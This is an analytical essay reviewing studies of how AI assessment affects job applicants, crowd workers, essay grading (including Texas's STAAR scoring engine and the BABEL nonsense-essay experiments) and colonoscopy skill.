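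People have a reason to polish their self-descriptions for any assessor, so Study 3 added a group whom nobody would assess. Among the 1,138 people who completed both stages, the average analytical score was 5.42 out of 7 for this group, 5.60 for people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People adjusted their answers for both assessors, but more than twice as much for the AI. Goergen and colleagues treat the unassessed group's answers as approximately true, though people can be wrong about how they think even when they have no reason to exaggerate.

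At least four days later the participants came back, and the researchers again randomly told them to expect an AI or a human. Those who faced both assessors described themselves as more analytical to the AI, with an average rating of 6.00, than to the human, with 5.52. The shift also occurred in people who faced the AI first, who described themselves as less analytical once a human took over. This resembles abolishing the bonus at the call centre. The participants stopped stressing their analytical side when it no longer seemed useful, which looks like adaptation rather than value capture. But they had only a single survey's exposure, and applicants who spend years presenting themselves to software might respond differently.

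Goergen and colleagues also used Study 3 to estimate who would get the job. If an employer wanted people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would qualify only under AI assessment. The researchers chose this threshold as an example, and it lies at the average score under AI assessment, where a small shift moves many people across it. They found similar patterns at other thresholds. People also answer the same questions a little differently from one week to the next, so some of the 27% would probably have crossed the threshold even with the same assessor. Few employers would hire on a self-rating alone. The figure shows that a modest average shift can change who passes a cut-off, but it isn't an estimate of how many hiring decisions AI has changed.

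In exploratory results from Study 3, people who expected an AI to assess them also rated themselves lower on creativity, risk-taking, effort, and attention to ethical and social considerations. If other researchers can replicate this, applicants are hiding these qualities as well as their intuition.

### Changing what applicants believe

In the later studies, participants applied to join a real pool of research participants. They ranked eight attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. Each participant's score is the sum of the ranks they gave the four analytical attributes. It ranges from 10, if all four come first, to 26, if all four come last, and an even mix gives 18. The table shows median scores, and lower scores mean a more analytical self-description.

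| Study | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 16 | None |
| 5a | 20 | 18 | 20 (AI assessor, after participants questioned their expectations of it) |
| 5b | 20 | 19 | 21 (AI assessor, after participants explained why it might focus on intuition) |
| 6 | 20 | 18 | 19 (AI assesses first, a human makes the final decision) |

Moving a single analytical attribute up two places, past two intuitive ones, produces a two-point difference. Ranking also forces people to lower one kind of attribute when they raise the other, so the rankings alone can't show that they wanted to hide their intuition. Study 1 is better evidence for that, because its participants rated the two separately and still played their intuition down.

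Study 5a tested whether the effect comes from what people believe about AI. The researchers asked one group to consider that their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong and to write down reasons. This group then described themselves much as they would have to a human. In Study 5b, the researchers said more bluntly that it was a misjudgment to think an algorithm can't process emotions and intuition, and asked participants for a reason why it might focus on these qualities. This group described themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human assessor did.

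Far more people dropped out of the groups that had to write something (196 in Study 5a, compared with 27 and 28 in the other two groups). If mostly analytical people left, those who remained would look less analytical even if nobody had changed their mind. But the reversal in Study 5b fits the simpler explanation that people emphasise whatever they think the assessor wants.

The AI assessment effect therefore depends on what people believe AI values, whether or not hiring software rewards it. Goergen and colleagues point out that the belief may be wrong, since AI is getting better at detecting and imitating emotion. This doesn't fit neatly with the argument about narrowing, because applicants adapt before they know what the system rewards. A call-centre agent soon learns from her pay what the software counts, but a rejected applicant rarely learns why, so a mistaken belief about hiring software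 could last for years. It could also fade quickly as people get used to chatbots that talk fluently about feelings.

*How AI Assessment Tools Affect Job Candidates’ Behavior* (American Association for Physician Leadership, 2025), the researchers' summary of their work for managers, advises companies to explain exactly what their AI evaluates and to make clear that it can give weight to creativity and emotional intelligence. This would correct a false belief, provided the company's AI does give weight to them. But Study 5b suggests that applicants would change what they emphasise without becoming more candid, for example by talking more about empathy if an employer says it counts.

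They also suggest checking whether applicants' answers grow more alike over time, which would be useful evidence on narrowing. A single experiment can show that people shift in the same direction, but only several years of records could show whether an employer's applicants have become harder to tell apart.

Study 6 comes closest to ordinary decision support. Some of its 2,330 participants learned that an AI would handle the first stages of assessment and a human would make the final decision. Their median score fell halfway between those of the other two groups. Perhaps they reasoned that they had to satisfy the AI before any human would see their application. The summary for managers recommends training recruiters to compensate for the remaining effect. That will be difficult, because a recruiter can't tell which applicants have exaggerated and which are simply analytical.

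### Captions for an AI judge

People can call themselves analytical without changing how they work. Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) examined the work itself in *When an AI Judges Your Work*. In November 2024, they paid 208 online workers in the United States to write captions for 20 pictures of everyday scenes, such as a street vendor squeezing oranges. They told 105 of the workers that ChatGPT would grade the captions, and the other 103 that a graduate student would.

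Everyone knew that captions would be judged on how interesting, effortful and accurate they were. A caption ranked in the top 30% for its picture earned a dollar bonus. Because the bonus depended on rank, nobody had a reason to try less hard if they expected ChatGPT or the student to mark generously.

Workers who expected ChatGPT wrote longer captions than the others (251 characters on average, compared with 229) and spent less time on each (85 seconds, compared with 94). They were probably faster because they pasted text into 20.1% of their captions, while the others did so in 10.4%. Pasting is a rough sign of outside help, often from ChatGPT itself. When the researchers analyzed pasted and typed captions separately, the difference in time disappeared, but workers who expected ChatGPT still wrote more.

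It is less clear whether the captions were worse. ChatGPT and three graduate students each graded all of them on a scale up to nine points. ChatGPT gave the captions written for ChatGPT an average of 6.05 and those written for a human 6.32. The students slightly preferred the captions written for ChatGPT, giving them an average of 5.07 and those written for a human 4.97.

Much of this disagreement comes from length. An extra 100 characters raised the grade students gave by about one point and the grade ChatGPT gave by half a point. The captions written for ChatGPT were 22 characters longer than those written for a human, which would add about 0.22 points to the students' grades, but the students graded them only 0.10 points higher. At equal length, they would have scored about 0.12 points lower. After adjusting for length, both the students and ChatGPT preferred the captions written for a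 human, by 12% to 21% of a standard deviation.

Adjusting for length is fair if the extra characters were padding. But the workers wrote more because they expected ChatGPT to judge them, and if a customer wants detailed captions, the adjustment discounts part of what she is paying for. An employer who relied on the students' unadjusted grades would have noticed no decline.

Almog and colleagues asked the workers how happy a high score would make them, apart from the money. Those graded by a human averaged 4.41 out of 5, and those graded by ChatGPT averaged 4.09. Some people may take more care when a person will read their work, and they may also expect a person to disapprove of AI help. Almog and colleagues cite a 2024 working paper by Awuah, Krenk and Yanagizawa-Drott, in which people evaluating applications to a charity marked down cover letters that seemed to come from ChatGPT, although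 nobody had told them to.

The experiment also shows why employers might switch to AI assessment even if the work gets a little worse. Grading every caption with ChatGPT cost $11.67 and took a day of programming. The three students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

None of this shows that the workers' abilities changed. The session lasted about 75 minutes, and the workers, like the participants in Study 3, might have changed their approach as soon as they had a different assessor.

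### What language models reward

Applicants expect hiring software to look for analytical people, but there is better evidence that language models favour applications written by language models. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) started with 2,245 real résumés from before AI writing tools were common. They removed each applicant's short introductory summary and had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. They then asked each model to choose the stronger of two summaries of the same applicant, its own and the human one, without saying which was which.

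The researchers measure bias as the chance that a model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the other one. A model without a preference would score zero. The major models scored between 67% and 82%, even after the researchers adjusted for writing quality. Given two equally good summaries, a model with a bias of 67% picks its own about 84 times in 100, and a model with a bias of 82% picks its own about 91 times.

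Xu and colleagues tested whether the models preferred AI-written summaries simply because they were better written than most applicants' own. They adjusted for many features of the text, including its length, its tone and how analytical it sounded, and had 18 people compare pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The preference remained after both checks, though only three people judged each pairing of writers, and no list of features captures everything that makes writing good. Because the adjustment covered analytical tone, a preference for analytical prose does not fully explain the result. An applicant who follows the common belief and stresses her logic in her own words may therefore gain less than one who lets a chatbot write about her.

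An applicant may benefit from using AI to write her summary even if she doesn't know which model the employer uses. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of two rival models, but GPT-4o and a large Llama model had no consistent preference between their own text and another model's. These two seem to favour machine-written prose in general.

The researchers simulated hiring in 24 occupations to see how the bias might affect applicants. Applicants who wrote their summaries with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. If 10 in 100 applicants who wrote their own summaries made the shortlist, 12 to 16 in 100 who used the model would. The advantage was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting, and smaller in agriculture and the arts.

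Real employers may see less of this bias, because the models in the experiment read only the summaries, with no work history and no job to match them to, and companies have since released newer models. Telling a model to ignore where the text came from, or combining its vote with those of smaller models, also cut the bias by 17% to 63%.

Human readers also reward machine help, at least when they don't recognise it. The students in the caption experiment gave higher grades to captions with pasted text, and Xu and colleagues cite research by Wiles and colleagues (2025) in which algorithmic help with résumés led to more hiring. Some of the advantage would therefore remain even if people read every application.

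This preference rewards access to a tool rather than anything the applicant can do, so it is not a narrower idea of ability. It affects standards indirectly. An employer could once learn something about an applicant's writing from the way she introduced herself. If most summaries come from the same few models, they no longer show how well applicants write, as Goodhart's law would predict, and an applicant who writes well has to show it some other way. Employers could recover some of that information by asking for a short piece of writing at the interview.

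### What jobs require

If employers are changing their idea of a good worker, their job advertisements should show it. *Artificial Intelligence and Skills* (2026), a study of online vacancies, found that firms with more AI capability write more uniform advertisements for the same occupation and are less ambiguous about the skills they want. The study attributes this to a better understanding of what the jobs involve. That would help applicants, who could stop guessing what employers want. But a uniform description leaves out local detail. A branch that needs a bookkeeper who can also calm down suppliers may end up with an advertisement that mentions only the bookkeeping.

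Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, looked for a similar change across the whole American labour market. They used O*NET, a public database that rates about 120 abilities, skills and areas of knowledge by how important each is in an occupation and what level the job requires. They multiplied the two ratings and compared the results for 2011 and 2025.

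They measured exposure to AI in two ways. The first uses the scores of leading AI models on 383 benchmarks, standard tests of tasks such as mathematics or coding. Software matched each benchmark's description to the O*NET definitions closest in meaning, so a capability counts as exposed if models do well on the tests that resemble it. Deductive reasoning ranked highest on this measure. The second counts publications about AI that mention terms connected with a capability, so it reflects researchers' attention more than the models' performance.

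Within an occupation, requirements rose more for capabilities with greater exposure to AI. The effect was small: an increase of 0.25 on the 0-to-1 exposure scale went with a rise of about half a percentage point over the whole period. But for entire occupations, the same increase in exposure went with a fall in total requirements of 3.5 percentage points on the benchmark measure and 6.5 on the publication measure. Cantarella and colleagues conclude that AI is making jobs more specialised, with higher demands in some areas and less breadth overall.

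The study measures "breadth" by adding up the requirements, and this total can fall without a job becoming narrower. The invented figures below show two jobs that start out the same.

| Capability | Both jobs in 2011 | First job in 2025 | Second job in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 80 | 90 | 72 |
| Writing | 60 | 55 | 54 |
| Negotiation | 40 | 25 | 36 |
| Teaching others | 20 | 10 | 18 |
| Total | 200 | 180 | 180 |

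Both jobs lose 20 points of "breadth", but the first has narrowed to analysis, while the second requires a tenth less of every capability and keeps the same balance between them. The result within occupations makes the first pattern more plausible but doesn't establish it, because it only compares capabilities with one another. Most requirements fell over the period in every broad group of occupations, so requirements for some of the capabilities with high exposure may have fallen less than the others without rising.

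The exposure measures are also rough. Within occupations, they correlate only weakly with each other (0.24). The software matched a coding test to the ability to recognise speech, and stamina came out as the most exposed capability in the publication count. Cantarella and colleagues attribute the stamina result to research on robots, but their search for stamina also included the phrase "sustained performance", which people may well use about software.

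Timing is a bigger problem for any claim that AI caused these changes. The comparison begins in 2011, while the benchmark scores cover only 2023 to 2025. Where O*NET had no new figures for 2025, the researchers used the most recent earlier ones, excluding only occupations last updated before 2013, so some of the "after" figures may be older than ChatGPT. A statistical check based on jobs' characteristics before AI supports the main estimate for changes within occupations, but the result on breadth has no such check. It compares 372 occupations at two points in time, and the most exposed ones, such as mathematicians and statisticians, have changed for many other reasons.

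The result within occupations also shrinks when the researchers leave out importance and look only at the level a job requires, and on the publication measure it disappears. Much of the change may therefore be in how important people consider a capability, rather than in how good at it a worker has to be. That would be closer to redefinition than to the deskilling in the paper's subtitle. O*NET describes jobs, so it can't show whether the people in them have lost any ability.

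Economists who expect AI to take over analytical work often predict that social skills will become more valuable. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2025) modelled each occupation as a bundle of tasks and each worker as better at some tasks than others. When a machine takes over one task, the remaining tasks make up more of the job, and a worker's pay depends on how good she is at those. They assumed that language models would automate information processing. In highly exposed occupations, such as office administration, they find that people who specialise in processing information leave and earn less, while those who are best at dealing with customers and coordinating others stay and earn more.

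Freund (2026) presents this projection as an "if-then" analysis in his slides on the work, and it depends entirely on the "if". If chatbots also took over conversations with customers, office workers who are good with people would lose the same protection. *Who is Afraid of AI?*, a policy brief from the Council on Economic Policies, gives the assumption some support. It counts jobs with a lot of personal contact, such as nursing aide, among those least exposed to current AI. It also associates exposure with a more skilled workforce and finds no detectable effect on firms' total employment. But a job can be safe from automation without employers wanting more people to do it or paying them better.

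The projection and the O*NET study may conflict less than they appear to. Oral comprehension and active listening are among the capabilities most exposed on the benchmark measure, and anyone who deals with customers needs both. A job could become narrower and more social at the same time. Suppose software takes over the calculations in a payroll office, and the clerks now mostly explain deductions to worried colleagues. The office would need patient listeners more than before, but many applicants would present themselves as analysts if it also used AI to screen them.

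## Student writing graded by machine

Computers graded student essays decades before they screened job applicants. Ellis Page of the University of Connecticut started Project Essay Grade in December 1964 and published an account of it in 1966. Computers of the time couldn't judge the qualities teachers look for in an essay, such as apt word choice, so Page used countable features that tended to accompany good writing. He called the qualities "trins", because they are of intrinsic interest, and the countable features "proxes", because they approximate the trins. For example, students with a good vocabulary tend to use fewer common words, and a program can check an essay against a list of common words without understanding any of them.

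*Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (Page, 1967) describes how the program learned to grade. At least four teachers judged the overall quality of 272 essays by students in grades 8 to 12. Clerks typed the essays onto punched cards, and the program measured 30 features, including commas, prepositions, spelling mistakes and word length. A statistical method called regression then weighted these features so that their sum matched the teachers' scores as closely as possible.

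### How an essay gains points

An invented formula with only three features shows how such a program works. Suppose that regression on a thousand essays, scored by teachers from 1 to 6, gives

score = 0.005 × number of words + average letters per word + 0.05 × number of commas − 3.

The table applies the formula to three versions of one student's essay.

| Version | Words | Letters per word | Commas | Score |
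|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 300 | 4.2 | 12 | 3.3 |
| Padded | 400 | 4.7 | 20 | 4.7 |
| Tightened | 240 | 4.1 | 10 | 2.8 |

The student pads her essay by repeating her main point in a new paragraph and swapping short words for long ones. She gains 1.4 points, though her argument is no better. When she tightens the essay by cutting the repetition and adding the example her argument needed, she loses half a point. The scoring formula may still be accurate for the thousand essays it came from, because students who write well also tend to write more and know longer words. As Goodhart's law predicts, it stops being accurate when students write to raise their scores.

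Page's results were still impressive. Four teachers and the program scored 138 essays that he had not used to set the weights. Page labelled the five judges A to E without revealing which was the computer. The correlations between any two judges' scores ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and he called the five indistinguishable for practical purposes. The teachers agreed with one another only moderately. A formula fitted to several teachers' scores averages out their individual quirks and off days, which may have helped such a crude program match them.

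Because critics expected the computer to fail on creativity, Page asked 32 English teachers to rate 256 essays on five traits, with eight teachers rating each essay. The same 30 counts predicted the teachers' ratings of creativity (a correlation of 0.71) about as well as their ratings of mechanics, such as spelling and punctuation (0.69). The program evidently matched the teachers' creativity ratings without measuring most of what makes an essay creative. It largely ignored word order, so a scrambled copy of a creative essay would have received much the same score as the original.

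### Nonsense essays

In 2014 Les Perelman, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and three undergraduates built the BABEL Generator, which generates pages of gibberish from up to three keywords. *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* (Perelman, 2020) reports that its essays got high scores from all four grading programs the team could try. One was e-rater, made by the Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the entrance test for American graduate schools. Perelman submitted 38 nonsense essays to the test's practice website. None scored below 4 out of 6, and 16 got a 6. One of these contains the sentence "Gravity catalyzes brains to transmit pendulums to remuneration." Fourteen of the 16 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit.

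ETS researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018) responded in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* with a program they had trained, which distinguished BABEL essays from genuine ones without error. It flagged only 76 of 434,656 responses from real exams, and human graders had already given those the lowest score or rejected them as unscorable. The researchers also cite an experiment in which colleagues replaced up to 5% of an essay's words with longer, rarer synonyms, and between 80% and 90% of the scores didn't change.

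Perelman thinks the detector is unnecessary because students can't use the generator in an exam. He worries instead that test-preparation companies teach students to pad their essays and memorise long words. The experiment with synonyms partly addresses this worry, but 5% of a 200-word essay is only ten words, and a coached student can do much more than that. The detector would presumably also miss the padded essay in the table, because that essay is coherent.

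The test makers have mainly defended their programs by pointing to agreement with human graders. Klapheke, in *’Tis hard to say, if greater Want of Skill*, describes a competition with a $100,000 prize for the best grading program. Shermis and Hamner (2012) found afterwards that such programs performed about as well as people. But human graders use shortcuts too. They tend to give longer essays higher scores, as Education Week (1995) noted in an article on Page's later work. A program that also gives longer essays higher scores will agree with them more closely.

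Agreement between machine and human scores on essays written for a human reader is also weak evidence of agreement on essays by students coached to please a program. ETS researchers, whom Perelman quotes, found that e-rater scored essays from mainland China over half a point higher than human graders did. They suspected the cause was coaching schools where students memorise long passages, which a person may recognise as off topic. Perelman suggests that e-rater may also have scored these essays higher because it misses more than half of all mistakes with "a" and "the". The program also scored African American students lower than human graders did.

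According to the blog Caffeinated Rage (2018), an ETS scientist defended writing for the program, telling NPR that if students are clever enough to include everything an automated system checks for, "that's no longer gaming, that's good writing". This would be true if the system covered everything that matters in an essay, but the invented formula above doesn't.

### Language models as graders

A language model processes the whole text, including the order of the words, so gibberish should be less likely to earn a good grade. It is less clear whether the model grades as a teacher would. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring*, reviewed the research and found mixed results that depended heavily on context. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) found that agreement depends on the model, the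 prompt and the institution. A university that wants to use a model therefore needs to test it on its own students' work, and again when the model changes.

Researchers often measure agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 if two graders always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance would predict. A two-point difference between graders counts four times as much as a one-point difference. In *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B reached about 0.6 when it gave essays a single overall score. Models were stricter than people on mechanics, possibly because human graders make allowances when they know a student is still learning English, and the models did not have that information. The study compared the models with only one human score per essay, so some of the disagreement may be due to human error.

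*Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that two models marked essays down for informal language and for phrasing typical of non-native speakers. In maths and programming, they could recognise a correct answer however the student had worded it. The study advises schools to limit automated grading to such subjects until somebody can remove the bias. That advice fits poorly with its finding that the models' maths scores had no correlation with human scores. The correlation could be low because nearly every answer deserved the same score, but then the maths results would be weak evidence of how well the models grade.

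The older program overrated many non-native writers, and these models underrate them. A student with a good argument and clumsy English may therefore do well or badly depending on which software her school buys.

### Computer grading in Texas

Students in Texas take a state test called STAAR every year from third grade. In 2023 the state redesigned it to include six to seven times as many questions that students answer in their own words. That December, the Texas Education Agency began scoring these answers with an "automated scoring engine". The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that the engine was trained on 3,000 responses that people had scored in two rounds, and that it would save $15 million to $20 million a year. The agency objects to calling the engine AI, partly because it doesn't learn from one answer to the next.

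The scores count toward an A-to-F rating for every school and district, and after repeated bad ratings the state can close a school or replace an elected school board.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* covers 9,690,388 answers from the reading and writing tests. An automated scoring engine alone scored 72.2% of them. People scored the rest, and their scores replaced the engine's. They read a random 10%, along with answers that had unusual features, such as many unfamiliar words, and answers the engine estimated it was likely to misjudge. This design should help guard against narrowing by sending odd essays to human readers, but it may miss an original essay in ordinary words, which the engine can misjudge with high confidence. The report calls the scoring "accurate, reliable, and fair" and relies on the procedures of Cambium Assessment, the company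 that makes the engine.

The first dispute was about how many answers got zero. Texas AFT, a teachers' union, pointed out that about 8 in 10 written answers on one English exam got zero in autumn 2023, compared with about a quarter in the spring, when only people did the scoring. The agency replied that most students who sit the exam in December are retaking it after a low score. It also said that an incoherent answer can get zero on the redesigned test, whereas previously only a blank one did. The new rule probably can't explain the difference from the spring, because the redesign was already in place by then. The mix of students might, but the superintendent of the Lewisville district, where some students take the test for the first time in December, also saw a "drastic increase" in zeros.

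The second dispute is about rescoring. A district can ask for a person to rescore a test, and pays $50 if the score stays the same. KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026) reports 2,758 requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. More than 13,300 scores rose in 2026, about 21% of those challenged.

This doesn't mean the engine gets a fifth of its scores wrong, because districts pick tests that look underscored. A review can also raise a score but never lower it, so even a fair grader who sometimes errs in both directions would produce only increases. People had given the original score in 42% of the successful challenges, so the engine can't be the whole problem. They score only about a quarter of all answers, but they get the difficult ones, so this doesn't show that they grade worse than the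 engine. Overall, less than 0.5% of written answers on the reading tests changed score.

A group of districts sued the state over the test in 2024 and lost in July 2025. Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025) quotes the court's opinion that rescoring can show whether a machine and a person agree, "but not necessarily which one was 'right'". But some results from that summer are hard to explain as ordinary disagreement. Dallas challenged about 450 third-grade tests, and 85% of the scores rose. In nearly 40% of cases, they rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Across Texas, scores rose on about 70% of the third-grade tests that districts challenged, which suggests that something went wrong with that grade's test.

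Small grading errors can matter to a student. At one Dallas high school, a review changed seven students' English test results from failing to passing. One of them could stay in a sports class with the basketball team instead of taking remedial English.

The engine helps the state afford a test with more written answers. The agency's director of student assessment told The Texas Tribune that he wanted to keep as many of them as possible, but people take very long to score them. If the realistic alternative is multiple choice, the engine widens what the test covers, even if it scores the writing imperfectly. But Texas could also pay people to score the answers. Based on the agency's estimate, this would cost about $5 or $6 more for each of the 3.2 million students who took the reading test in 2026.

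Part of the narrowing comes from the scoring rules, which a human grader would also have to follow. An essay with a central idea can still get zero for ideas if it lacks an introduction or conclusion and does little to develop or organise its argument. It then automatically gets zero for spelling and grammar. A former grader told The Austin Chronicle that fifteen years ago a student could get full credit for a fantasy story.

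Teachers have begun to prepare students for automated grading. Sarah Walker, who teaches English in Austin, told The Austin Chronicle that she thought she had used AI to score one set of practice essays, because "this is who's going to be your evaluator". The Brownsville district added automated scoring to its test preparation in 2024. Neither example shows whether students now write differently. A school could test this by telling a random half of a class that a model will grade their essays, as in the experiment with picture captions, and having teachers compare the essays without knowing which students were told.

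### When a polished essay proves little

Walker also had her students write a long research paper by hand until the final draft, to keep them from using chatbots. She had reason to worry about typed essays. As ETS explains, students who write accurate, well-organised prose often reason well too, so graders could treat good prose as a sign of good reasoning. A chatbot can write such prose without the student doing the reasoning, which makes it a weaker sign for both human graders and grading programs.

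In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Yao (2026) argues that an exercise can be worth keeping even after its product has become easy to get. Yao assumes that AI carries out every task flawlessly once somebody has specified the goal and the constraints, because the usual reason for students to learn to write essays, that chatbots make mistakes, gets weaker each time the software improves. But the AI has no authority to decide which goals are worth pursuing, whose interests count, or who must answer for the result. People still have to decide these things, and they learn how through practice. Writing an essay, for instance, may teach a student what counts as evidence and when to resist a conclusion.

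Yao names five capacities that people and institutions need when they delegate work to AI:

- End-setting is the capacity to state and revise goals, and to notice when a metric has displaced its purpose.
- Reason-giving means explaining why a result deserves trust, in terms that other people can test.
- Contestability is the capacity to challenge a decision, with enough standing for the challenge to have an effect.
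- Refusal and revision belong together, because saying no to automation achieves little if nobody can rebuild the older way of working.
- Participation means taking part in shared practices, such as seminars, where people learn standards by having others object to what they say.

Yao uses the term "capacity dissolution" for cases where an essay, decision or service is still there, but the people who rely on it can no longer explain, challenge or correct it. This differs from deskilling, which concerns what a person can do unaided. A club treasurer who has forgotten long division, but can still explain the accounts and spot a mistake in them, has lost a skill without any capacity dissolution. Capacity dissolution can also happen without deskilling. Every English teacher in a district may still be able to score an essay by hand, while a mother who asks why her son got zero can't find anyone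 to tell her.

Yao adds that people can lose capacities even where they have a formal right to appeal. Texas lets parents challenge a score, but the principal of the Dallas high school thought few families there would risk the $50 fee.

The argument is conceptual analysis. Yao measures no loss of learning and doesn't present the five capacities as a tested scale. The argument also relies heavily on the assumption of flawless execution, since Yao stipulates from the start that decisions about goals stay with people. Someone who expects institutions to hand over those decisions as well will want an argument against doing so, because Yao only rules it out by definition.

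The argument also leaves open how many people need each capacity. Yao accepts that a society can spread them among experts, intermediaries such as teachers, and the people a decision affects. The argument therefore requires that somebody be able to judge evidence, but not that every sixteen-year-old learn to do it by writing essays. Experiments could show whether essays teach this better than debates or laboratory work. AI might also help teach it. Yao distinguishes a tutor that asks a student to explain a step before it responds from one that finishes the assignment for her, though the same program can do either.

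### Oral examination and records of the process

Yao wants schools to assess whether a student can defend her work, whatever help she had with it. For a research essay, a teacher might ask her to justify her main sources, check a chatbot's claim against the original document, and answer an objection she hasn't seen before. Banning AI wouldn't test these abilities. A student may write a shallow essay without any help, and one who asks a chatbot for a counterargument may change her mind because of it.

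An oral examination tests understanding more directly than an essay does, because the student can't prepare for every follow-up question. But it also rewards quick recall and confident speech. A student who stammers or needs time to think may understand her essay fully but defend it badly. If oral examinations replace essays, the range of abilities being assessed changes without becoming wider, and students have less reason to practise building and revising an argument over several pages.

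The range of abilities assessed is wider if students both write the essay and discuss it, but this takes more of teachers' time. Twenty minutes with each of 120 students takes 40 hours for one assignment. A teacher could question a random fifth of them in eight hours. That would give every student a reason to understand their own essay, though it would be a poor basis for comparing students' scores.

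In process-based assessment, teachers judge how students worked from their drafts, version histories or notes on their decisions. They can then credit abilities that don't show in a finished essay, such as dropping a weak source or noticing halfway through that the question was wrong. Yao warns against asking students for every prompt they typed, since nobody will read the record and it is poor evidence of their judgement, and prefers a short note on where they changed their approach. But a chatbot can write that note, along with a believable series of drafts. A version history is harder to fake, but it requires the school to monitor students while they write.

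Of these methods, answering an unseen objection in the classroom is probably the hardest to fake, and students can answer in writing if speaking puts them at a disadvantage. But it tests only a small part of what goes into a long essay, so a school would still need the essay to assess the rest. Oral answers may also end up being graded by machine. Cahill and colleagues mention a system that already scores spoken responses automatically, and a school that can't spare 40 hours for conversations may well want one.

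## Doctors who detect disease with AI help

Applicants and caption writers changed their behavior when they expected an AI to assess them, but nobody tested whether they had lost an ability. Researchers in Poland came closer to testing for such a loss in experienced doctors who perform colonoscopies.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a flexible tube with a camera through the large bowel, then inspects the bowel wall on a screen while drawing the tube back out. She is looking mainly for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer if they aren't removed. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one.

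Patients are less likely to develop bowel cancer later if their doctor has a high adenoma detection rate. The profession also uses this rate as a measurable proxy for skill, and it is a fairly good one because a doctor can't easily raise it without finding adenomas. But it doesn't count a second adenoma in the same patient, or sessile serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can lead to cancer.

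Detection software draws a box on the camera image around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth on the bowel wall. The doctor decides whether to look closer and whether to remove it.

### A fall in unaided detection

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, 2025). A trial at these centres switched the software on for some days and off for others, so the researchers could compare the unaided colonoscopies doctors did after they began working with AI with those from the three months before. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had 27.6 years of experience on average.

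Before the software arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after it arrived, they found adenomas in 145 of the 648 patients they examined without it (22.4%). The rate fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true fall could be considerably smaller or larger. Adjusting for patients' age and sex barely changed the result.

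The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five women doctors and from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men, though the men's drop could be chance. The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest drops. Unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones, and Budzyń and colleagues accept that this may explain the large drop at those centres. It would explain the overall fall only if the autumn of 2021 had been an unusually good period for the whole group.

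The patients may also have changed. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres gave the freed appointments to people on their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The researchers could adjust for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they can't rule out that the doctors worked faster.

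The results from the days with AI make a change in patients more plausible. With the software on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 patients, which is less than they had found without it a few months earlier. If the software helps and the patients were similar, the doctors should have beaten their old rate. Either their own detection had declined by more than the software could make up, or the patients in the second period had fewer adenomas to find. (The gap between 25.3% and 28.4% is also small enough to be chance once the researchers adjust for other factors.)

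In unaided examinations, the doctors found 0.062 advanced adenomas, the ones most likely to become cancer, per colonoscopy before AI was introduced and 0.063 after. These growths are too uncommon for a study of this size to detect a modest change, but the results don't suggest that the doctors began to miss many of them.

Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word, because the doctors kept practising without it. They did 648 unaided colonoscopies in the second period, not many fewer than in the first. A skill built up over 27 years would be surprising to lose after three months of slightly reduced use. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the software become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while the software was on. Such a lapse of attention could both begin and end within weeks.

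### Results with the software on, and after its removal

Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. Results vary widely between individual trials. *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice* found no significant improvement in experienced doctors' detection rate, which was 43% without AI and 44% with it, but cites an Italian trial in which the rate rose from 40% to 54%. Mori, Kopylov and colleagues point out in *Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy* that an analysis of non-randomised studies from everyday practice found no gain.

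The Polish results suggest one reason trials might overstate the benefit of AI. A trial compares colonoscopies with AI to colonoscopies without it. If doctors who use AI get worse at working without it, the gap grows, although no patient is better off. In Poland, AI seems to add 2.9 percentage points compared with unaided colonoscopies in the same months, but to subtract 3.1 compared with those in the months before AI was introduced.

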